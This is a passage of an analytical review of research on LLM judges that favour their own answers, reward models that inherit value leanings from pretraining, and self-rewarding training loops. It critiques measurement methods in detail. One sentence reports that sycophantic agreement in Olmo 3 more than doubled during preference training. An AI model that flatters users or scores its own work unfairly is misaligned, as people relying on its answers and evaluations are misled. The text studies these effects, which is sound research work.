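The correction can change the sign of a result. On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen 50.0%. Compared with its opponent, then, Qwen seems to favour itself by 2.3 points. But the panel gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2. (If Qwen and the panel disagreed on a quarter of the prompts, the standard error would also be about 2.2 points, so it's safest to read this as no detectable self-preference.)

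Small models favoured their own answers much more. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models judge their own work more fairly.

Random judging could also explain the 41.7. If the smallest model can't tell good answers from bad and chooses at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time. If the panel picks them 8% of the time, which is plausible for a tiny model against a 70B one, the small model's DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference for its own answers.

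The results for closed models have a related problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its verdict on 46% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. On the rest, it picked its own answer 96.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the panel. Those remaining pairs were probably more lopsided, which may explain some of the gap.

### Comparing equally bad answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for judges that simply can't tell. They first split the measured bias in two. Let a be the share of items on which the judge's own answer really is better. Let U be the average probability with which it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and E the same average when it is better. Then

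measured bias = (1 − a) × U − a × (1 − E).

The first part, U, is undeserved credit the judge gives itself, and the second is merit it fails to notice. Only the first can be harmful self-preference, so the analysis focuses on U. A high U is not enough to show self-preference, though. A judge that flips coins has a U of 50%, but it also favours other models' bad answers half the time.

The control does this item by item:

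1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than some reference answer.
2. Find other models whose answers to that question were also worse than the reference.
3. Have the judge compare each of those answers with the reference.
4. Subtract its average vote for them from its vote for its own answer.

A judge may support its own bad answer because the question is difficult. An equally difficult question with someone else's bad answer should produce the same confusion, without giving the judge an answer of its own to favour. Subtracting the judge's support for the other bad answer from its support for its own gives the extra support for its own answer.

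The table below shows the effect of this for the small Qwen models. Every judge in it compared answers with Llama-3.1-70B's on AlpacaEval. The third column is the second minus the last.

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for other models' worse answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
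| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest models vote for bad answers about half the time, regardless of which model wrote them. The 32B model rarely votes for a bad answer, but it does so about twice as often when the answer is its own. This trend with size is the reverse of the trend in the DBG scores.

This also makes one of Chen and colleagues' mechanism experiments harder to interpret. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style, and the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. The drop could mean that the judge had favoured its own style. But rewriting may also have made the two answers more equal in quality. The panel's verdict would then move closer to 50%, and an undecided judge would look less biased without having changed.

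Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with the control, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That figure matches a plain average of the percentage reductions outside the news-summary data. Some of those reductions exceed 100%, which means that with the control, the judge voted less for its own bad answers than for other models' bad answers. Capping these reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

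The remaining 10% is unevenly spread. Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results, 28 still show significant self-preference. In those 28, the control removed about three quarters of the measured self-preference.

| Judge and dataset | Vote for its own worse answer | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 |
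| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 33.9% | −5.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSum news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The last two rows use the same kind of data as the 2024 finding about self-recognition. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries a little under half the time and for other models' inferior summaries about 70% of the time. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. The new experiment therefore found no self-preference in these judges that would need explaining by self-recognition, though it didn't test whether the two are correlated.

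I wouldn't conclude from this that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. The matching ensures only that both summaries lost to the reference, and one may have lost more narrowly than the other. GPT-4's summaries were also compared with those of newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which may have been better.

The MMLU result for Llama-3.3-70B is more reliable, because an answer key decides which answer is wrong. But it could still occur without the model favouring its own answers as such. A model that picks C when the correct answer is B will also vote for C as a judge, whichever model wrote it. Another model's wrong answer might be D, which the judge also rejects. In a further check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only the other models that had reached the same wrong answer. Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own by about 13 points on average across the three tests with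 answer keys. The averages in that check are inconsistent with the main results, so the exact size is doubtful, but some preference for its own answers seems to remain even when the other model's answer is the same.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute what the control removes to uncertainty on hard items. One reason to think so is that a judge's votes are about as undecided on other models' bad answers as on its own. But uncertainty can't explain everything the control removes. On MMLU questions that the tiny Llama-3.2-1B got right and Qwen2.5-32B got wrong, Qwen voted for its own wrong answer 99.9% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 91% of the time. There are probably few such questions, but several other judges show the same pattern. These judges vote for other models' wrong answers almost as consistently as for their own. They may share a false belief, or they may prefer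 a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. The control removes the effect of such a preference as well as the effect of uncertainty.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared only answers of about the same quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by 0.25 or less. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against equally rated ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers recorded how often the model picked its own answer both times, and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

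LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of such comparisons, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its score is +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its score is −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero.

A score near zero can also come from a judge that is unreliable. Llama-3.2-3B picked the same answer in both orders so rarely that both of its rates were 0.7%. Yang and colleagues therefore checked whether each model could pick the better of two answers when the answers' scores differed by at least 2.5. Thirteen of the 20 models did so at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8, and three fell in between.

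One of the four was Llama-3.3-70B, at −15.1 points, although it had favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on MMLU. The two methods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they make it hard to treat self-preference as a fixed trait of a model.

"Equal quality" is also an approximation. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when scoring the same answer, more than twice the threshold. The main results held when the researchers varied the threshold, and three human experts who grouped the answers by quality agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. Still, if LongCat's answers are slightly better in ways the two scorers missed, some of its apparent self-preference reflects a real difference in quality.

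Asking the judge to reason first, as many RLAIF systems do, doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes raised self-preference slightly. With the outcome-matched control, reasoning first lowered Llama-3.3-70B's figure on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 but raised Qwen2.5-14B's on MATH-500 from −2.8 to 18.4. It worked better to have the judge choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take the majority, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased judges.

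The most uniform evidence for self-preference comes from image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models that accept images to caption 4,500 pictures and to score their own and one another's captions. After the scores were put on a common scale, all 12 models rated their own captions higher than the other judges did on average. But a model that misreads a picture when writing the caption will probably misread it again when scoring, and the study has no outcome-matched control to separate this from self-preference.

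### Telling the judge who wrote it

In most of these experiments, the judge has to infer from the text whether an answer is its own, if it does so at all. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested authorship separately from writing style. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose 20 that would work well together. Each model did this 30 times. Because the sentences were prewritten and the models wrote no story, the wording of a selection could not reveal which model had made it. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

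The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher average scores than other models'. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge liked Kimi's selections too. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted

score = average + β × (own selection) + judge + selector + selection.

The judge term allows for harsh and lenient judges, and the selector term for models that make better selections. The last term covers differences between individual selections. β is then the extra score a judge gives its own work. With all ten judges, β was 0.18. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything the same one or two scores, it was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

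Two judges that gave nearly everything the same score produced the whole effect, probably for a reason similar to the one for the smallest Qwen model. If a model gives everything the same high score and other judges rate its selections poorly, it appears to favour its own. When the researchers instead kept all ten judges and let β differ between them, the average was again not significant, but the judges varied a good deal. Individual judges may therefore still favour or disfavour their own answers, even though the average is about zero.

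In a second experiment, the judges scored selections labelled, truly or falsely, as "your own selection" or as another language model's. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally when blind. On average, selections scored 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, which is not significant. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Six raised scores for "own" and lowered them for "other", while GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other" and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them for "own".

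Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect when the models judged research proposals. The "own" label added about 0.2 points out of 10 to the overall score but lowered the feasibility score, so the label doesn't just make a judge more generous.

These results count against the predictability explanation, since a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet it didn't favour them when authorship was hidden. I think this evidence is only suggestive, because the theory concerns predictable sentences, and a typical choice of ingredients is a different kind of thing. The results fit the recognition explanation a little better, because the judges did respond to authorship when the prompt stated it. In ordinary RLAIF the feedback model sees two unlabelled responses, so the label effect shouldn't arise. It could arise where a model reviews a reply that the conversation presents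 as its own, as in the revision step of Constitutional AI.

### Preferences that the panel shares

These controls all have the same limitation for testing whether AI feedback repeats inherited preferences. They use an answer key to identify the worse answer on MMLU or MATH-500, but on open-ended tasks they rely on other models, which have also been through post-training.

In the DBG score, the shared term c cancels much as it did in the earlier comparison of two judges. Suppose a judge has no bias of its own, and people like its answers and another model's equally, but all post-trained models score the judge's answers 0.85 higher because of their style. The judge and the panel both pick the judge's answers 70% of the time, while people would pick them 50% of the time. The DBG score is zero, so it doesn't reveal the 20-point excess.

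Chen and colleagues assume that the three panel members' biases are small or scatter around zero, in which case averaging removes them. Averaging does not remove a bias that all three share.

The outcome-matched control misses shared preferences at an earlier stage, when items are selected. It uses only items where the judge's own answer was worse, and on open-ended tasks the panel decides which items those are. If people would prefer the other answer but the judge and the panel both like the judge's style, the panel rates the judge's answer as better, and the item is excluded from the calculation.

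Equal-quality pairs have a similar problem. If GPT-5 and Gemini both overrate polish, the pairs they score as equal will include polished but worse answers paired with plain but better ones. A judge with the same bias will split its votes evenly and appear objective. Chae and colleagues' selector term and Koyama and colleagues' comparison between judges also rely on models' judgements of an answer's quality.

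Human checks are the obvious safeguard, but existing ones are small. Chen and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63% of pairs and the panel preferred it in 66%, but people and the panel agreed on only 74% of pairs. That much disagreement puts the margin of error on the 3-point difference at about 10 points. Both answers in each pair also came from Llama models, so the check could hardly reveal a preference for one developer's style over another's.

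Roytburg and colleagues measured how far the panel members agreed beyond chance and found values between 0.60 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. They take this as reassuring, and it does suggest that the labels aren't random, but a shared preference would also make the members agree. Roytburg and colleagues warn that the panel's labels may contain biases unrelated to authorship, and recommend human labels for future work.

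Measured self-preference can fall because models become more alike. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. The fine-tuned models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had post-trained separately. The researchers had expected shared data to make the two models' answers and judgments more similar, which gives each judge less basis for preferring its own answers. This can happen without either judge moving closer to what people want.

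## Judges before and after post-training

A base model has had no preference training, so if it favours its own answers as much as its post-trained version does, preference training probably didn't create the bias. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with the DBG score, which measures how much more often a judge picks its own answers than a panel of three other models picks them. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.6 points, and Meta's Instruct version scored 0.2. They conclude that post-training doesn't make self-preference worse.

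That may be true, but these two numbers are poor evidence for it.

### A weak writer and a strong one

The two versions of Llama appear to have judged the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the base model and the other from the Instruct model. If so, the published figures imply the following.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Panel picks that answer | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
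| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 43.8% | 18.2% | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82.0% | 81.8% | 0.2 |

The panel judged the Instruct model's answers to be much better than the base model's. The base model also picked the Instruct answer over its own 56.2% of the time. Its self-preference score is high only because the panel picked the Instruct answer even more often.

A judge that chose at random would pick its own answer half the time, which would give it a score of 31.8 in the base model's place and −31.8 in the Instruct model's place. The base model scored 25.6, which is lower than a random judge would score in its place. Roytburg and colleagues used a control to show that small models are often uncertain which answer is better, and this uncertainty could account for the base model's whole score.

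The Instruct model's score, however, could not have shown much bias, because it would have been only 18.2 even if the model had picked its own answer every time.

The judges also got different prompts. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Chen and colleagues first gave them two worked examples of a judgment. The Instruct models got none. When the researchers gave the Instruct models examples too, five of six win rates moved by 2 points or less. The sixth, the 82.0% in the table, fell to 78.0%. This suggests the examples aren't a large problem, although it can't show how they affected the base models.

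A more serious problem is that all three panel members are post-trained models, so any preference they share with the Instruct model counts as quality in the DBG score. If people picked the Instruct answer only 70% of the time, then measured against people's choices, the base model would favour its own answers by 13.8 points and the Instruct model by 12.0, and the difference between them would nearly disappear. Chen and colleagues checked the panel against people, but only on answers from post-trained models.

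Even a cleaner difference couldn't be attributed to RLHF. Meta's post-training included both imitation of example answers and training on preferences, and comparing the first and last versions can't separate their effects.

### Opponents at the same stage

A fairer comparison pairs each judge with an opponent of about its own size and stage of training. Chen and colleagues did this with the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and with the two further-trained versions of each discussed earlier, one post-trained by the developers and one fine-tuned on shared data (UltraChat, a set of conversations written by ChatGPT).

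| Both models are | Llama's DBG score | Qwen's DBG score |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| Post-trained by their developers | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuned on UltraChat | 2.1 | 1.1 |

(The paper prints the first row under the names of the Instruct models. That must be a slip, because it then gives the second row for the same models.)

Between the first two rows, Llama's score fell by 4.4 points and Qwen's rose by 5.5. If a judge and the panel disagreed on 30% of the 500 prompts, the standard error would be about 2.4 points for each score and about 3.5 for the difference between two scores, so either change could be due to chance. On this evidence, post-training has no consistent effect on self-preference, but an effect of several points in either direction would be easy to miss.

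Results were similar for three models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Alibaba's Instruct version scored 2.6 points, its reasoning model QwQ 0.6, and a version that DeepSeek trained on its own reasoning model's output 4.8. Each model judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The panel picked QwQ's answers 92.4% of the time, which left almost no room for QwQ to score higher.

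The control used by Roytburg and colleagues removed nearly all the self-preference on mathematics problems but much less on MMLU, where most judges still favoured their own answers. They suggest that post-training may have given the models a preference for certain ways of arguing, which then shows up in their answers. Testing this conjecture would require having base models judge the same items.

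### Fairer judges or the same taste

Chen and colleagues interpret the low scores in the last row as reduced self-preference. But the two scores together measure only how much the judges agree.

Let w_L be the share of prompts on which the Llama judge picks Llama's answer, w_Q the share on which the Qwen judge picks Llama's answer, and g the share on which the panel does. Llama's DBG score is w_L − g. Qwen's is (1 − w_Q) − (1 − g), or g − w_Q. Add them and the panel drops out:

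(w_L − g) + (g − w_Q) = w_L − w_Q.

The two scores always add up to the gap between the two judges, and the panel affects only how that gap is split between the scores. With the developers' own versions, Llama picked Llama's answers 54.0% of the time and Qwen picked them 40.3% of the time. That gap of 13.7 points is the sum of the two scores, 6.1 and 7.6. After the UltraChat training, the gap was 3.2 points.

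After training on the same conversations, the judges gave Llama's answers nearly the same win rate. They may have become fairer, or they may have acquired the same preferences, presumably ChatGPT's, since both had learned to write like it. Their own answers may also have become so similar that a preference for ChatGPT's style would not favor either model's answers, even if that preference was as strong as ever. Or both judges may have become less reliable, which would pull both win rates towards 50%.

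To test whether the fine-tuned judges favor ChatGPT's style, researchers could have them compare ChatGPT-style answers with answers in another style that people like equally well. A fair judge would choose each style about half the time. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

They do suggest that the last point or two of self-preference may come from pretraining, but those scores are within the margin of error. Research on reward models provides much better evidence that pretraining matters.

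### Love and freedom

A reward model starts out as a language model. Developers usually replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score, then train the model on preference labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of language model affects the scores.

The researchers studied ten reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench. Six started from Meta's Llama 3 models and four from Google's Gemma 2 models. Each reward model scored many single words as answers to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the researchers ranked the words by score.

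The researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words of agency, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and words of communion, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers calculated the median rank of the words in each list. They repeated this with 54 wordings of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best.

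Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the question about the worst thing, whereas a reward model that merely gave high scores to certain familiar words would rank them highly for both questions. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

They are also relative, because both groups of models put more communion words than agency words among their top ten answers on average. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

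A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher among the best things and lower among the worst, as expected of a real preference. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, whichever family ranked the words higher among the best things also ranked them higher among the worst, which looks more like a preference for the words than for what they stand for.

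Differences in data and methods among the developers of the ten reward models can't alone explain the split. One developer used the same preference data on both families, and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" while the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom".

### Tracing the difference to pretraining

If the difference comes from the language models, it should be visible before anyone fits a reward model. Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers. They found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained ones, which had not been trained on preference labels.

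They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Rearranging the formula for the ideal RLHF policy gives that reward. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the reward for that word is proportional to ln(q/p), apart from a constant.

Used directly, this mostly picks out junk. A meaningless fragment with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama gets 6.9. A word that rises from 10% to 60% gets only 1.8. The researchers therefore weighted each word by its average probability:

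score = ½(p + q) × ln(q/p).

Under this score, the word that rises from 10% to 60% gets 0.63 and the fragment gets almost zero. To check the score, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The score recovered all ten.

With Gemma 2 2B as the starting point and Llama 3.2 3B as the target, "Freedom" scored highest out of more than 85,000 words and "Love" scored lowest, apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1B to 70B parameters. The gap tended to grow with model size. That could mean larger models have stronger values, or only that they concentrate more probability on a single answer, which raises the weight in the formula.

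### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. One set of runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection. The gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training. Each moved towards the other, with the Gemma-based model raising its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raising its scores for words such as "families". The rankings then settled with a gap remaining.

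With subsets of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second collection, the gap shrank as the amount of data grew. It took about 100,000 pairs to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma.

That number isn't a general threshold. Reward models that started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap between them and the Llama-based models remained after 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. But that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities, so it may have preserved its preferences too.

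Preference labels can correct a reward model only on the kinds of questions they cover. Few people who compare chatbot replies ever have to choose between love and freedom, so the reward model has to extrapolate from their other choices, and how it does so depends on what it learned in pretraining. A person who had the same 77,000 labels and knew nothing else about people would also have to guess.

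The method's main weakness is that it relies on one-word answers, which chatbots aren't trained to give. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers of a few words showed similar patterns, but a preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on how a reward model scores two paragraphs about tax returns. They tracked the training runs with only one question, and they didn't train policies on the reward models to see whether the difference would carry over. They also started their runs from instruction-tuned models, so Meta's and Google's post-training may have contributed to the gap, although the gap was already present in the pretrained versions.

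There were no human rankings of the words either, so the results show that the two families differ, but not which is closer to how people would rank them.

### Pretraining, imitation and preferences

Other studies have followed models through training to see which stage has the most influence. Most measure what a model generates rather than how it judges, so they provide only indirect evidence about feedback models.

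In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, three times each with different random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases. One was the framing effect, in which a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fine-tuned.

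Many of these biases weren't visible in the base models. On one measure of belief bias, where a believable conclusion affects a model's view of the argument, OLMo scored 0.04 before its original instruction tuning and −0.32 after, on a scale from −1 to 1. T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining leaves a latent bias which fine-tuning brings out. If that's right, a base model could pass a test for some preference and still pass the preference on to its post-trained version. (A score near zero could also mean that the base model was answering more or less at random, which is the same difficulty as with the small Llama judge.)

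In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) give more weight to imitation. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models in stages and asked them 550 questions about contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. After Llama-3-3B imitated answers from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. After it imitated a different dataset, Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

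WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as prone to neutral, refusal-like replies. A new model trained on such answers can therefore acquire a habit of an RLHF-trained model without any training on preference labels. The PaLM 2 feedback models in the Google comparison may have acquired preferences this way.

Preference training on a standard dataset then changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which seems a little strong, since support for climate action rose by 27 points with one algorithm and 20 with another, though most changes were smaller. They think the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take the same position. If both answers in a pair are neutral about immigration, choosing one teaches the model nothing about immigration. When the researchers built pairs whose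 answers took different positions, preference training changed the model's stances.

Preference training can change a model's preferences when the paired answers differ in the relevant way. For example, sycophantic agreement in the 7B version of Olmo 3 more than doubled during preference training. Answers in almost every dataset differ in length, tone and reassurance, so we would most expect RLHF to change preferences about these traits.

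### Human and AI feedback on two starting models

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing the influence of the starting model with that of the feedback. It uses a task from research on politeness in which somebody has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and the model picks which of eight phrases the taster would say. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose something like "not amazing".

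The researchers fitted a formula to the choices:

value of a phrase = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression.

These letters are weights and are unrelated to the judge's three-part score. Information is how well the phrase conveys the real rating, kindness is how good it makes the listener feel, and impression is how well it shows the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The fitted weights describe what the model prioritizes.

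The eight policies covered every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (HH-RLHF, labeled by humans, and UltraFeedback, labeled by a model) and two algorithms. Training on UltraFeedback produced policies that gave more weight to information, while training on HH-RLHF produced policies that gave more weight to kindness. These weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Qwen gave information more weight than Llama did on both datasets, and the two models didn't converge with training.

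In this task, the choice of starting model seems to have mattered more than whether people or a model supplied the labels. The datasets also differ in their prompts and aims, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using human rather than AI feedback. Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained their models, so the effect of the starting model includes the effect of that post-training.

DPO learned directly from each dataset's preferences, while the PPO runs used scores from a single reward model, ArmoRM, for both datasets. All four PPO policies projected about the same balance of honesty and kindness, roughly 0.7 on a scale where 1 is all honesty. With DPO, Qwen reached almost 1 and Llama stayed lower. Murthy and colleagues treat the difference between the algorithms as minor, but it is what one would expect if a shared reward model led different policies to similar preferences. ArmoRM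 is one of the Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues examined.

### What this means for AI and human feedback

Using a feedback model that hasn't been through RLHF removes one source of inherited preferences, but the feedback still isn't neutral. The base model that labelled harm in the main Constitutional AI runs had biases from pretraining, and a different base model might have labelled some of the pairs differently.

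Comparing Gemma with Llama can reveal only the leanings particular to each model (b). If pretraining also gives every model some preference that people don't share (c), that could partly explain why models from competing companies make similar mistakes.

Human feedback has the same problem indirectly, because a pretrained model turns people's labels into a reward. In the Google comparison, the reward models trained on human labels and on AI labels both started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so some of the similarity between the RLAIF and RLHF policies may have come from that common starting point. The dialogue tasks had only a little over 40,000 training comparisons each, fewer than it took to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. That difference was measured on one-word answers, though, which are a rough guide to dialogue.

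The effect can be larger when the policy and the reward model share a base model. Suppose a policy starts out twice as likely to give an answer about relationships as an equally good one about achievement, and a reward model with the same leaning scores the first answer 0.1 higher. With τ at 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and becomes about 15 times as likely to give the first answer as the second. A reward model trained on the same human labels, but from a family with the opposite leaning, could instead score the second answer 0.1 higher. The policy would then be nearly 4 times as likely to give the second answer as the first.

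## Models that judge their own training data over several rounds

When a policy and its reward model initially share a bias, one round of training can amplify it. In self-rewarding training, the policy is also the judge. It scores its own answers, trains on the results, and then scores the next batch using the preferences it just learned. A small bias could grow with each round, but the model could also become a better judge as its answers improve.

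### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with the base model Llama 2 70B and some human data from Open Assistant, a collection of answers that people wrote and ranked. The model first learned to imitate 3,200 good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A version of the model had written those judgments, and the researchers kept only the ones that ranked the answers as people had. Each round then went as follows:

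1. Llama 2-Chat, a fixed model, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It scores each answer out of 5, three times, and averages the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the next round starts from the result.

The scoring instructions already favour a certain style, since the fourth point goes to answers "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective". The researchers ran two rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second.

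| | Before self-judging | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 (GPT-4 judging) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench score out of 10 (GPT-4 grading) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
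| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues say length may be a factor. Scores on the table's two tests with answer keys fell slightly, whereas Olmo 3's mathematics score rose along with its AlpacaEval score. That fits Yuan and colleagues' view that self-rewarding mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

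People preferred the later models too. The researchers compared answers blind on 50 prompts, and each model had a larger advantage over the imitation-only baseline than the one before. With 50 prompts, the margin of error on a win rate is about 14 points, so the comparison confirms that the models improved but gives only a rough idea of how much. The models also didn't rely entirely on their own judgments, because Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints to decide when each round should stop. Those checks may have ended training before any drift became serious.

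### Whether the judge improved

The judge's agreement with people rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the researchers added no new examples of judging after the start. This is the best evidence against simple drift, because agreement should have stalled or fallen if each round had only reinforced the model's own preferences.

A three-point improvement is small on a test with about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs. If the first and last judges disagreed on 15% of the pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, so the improvement is suggestive. Most of the judging skill came from people. Agreement was 65.1% before the model saw the human-filtered examples of judging. Those examples added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-judging added 3.

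The test also used answers written by people, and few of these would resemble the long, assistant-like answers that the judge's own training produces. A judge that had come to favour such answers could therefore keep a good score while getting worse at judging its own answers.

### A model that judges its own judgments

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran the loop for more rounds, with a smaller model, and had the model judge its own judgments as well as its answers. The model wrote several judgments of the same answer, then compared them two at a time and chose which was more accurate. In the first two rounds, it trained on these choices as well as on the usual pairs of answers. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained, and gave it some training in judging on the Open Assistant data.

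They also controlled length directly by choosing the shortest of the answers with nearly the top score as the winner and the longest of those with nearly the bottom score as the loser. Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval, with its length correction and GPT-4 as the judge.

| | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement with people, self-rewarding | Agreement with people, meta-rewarding |
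|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

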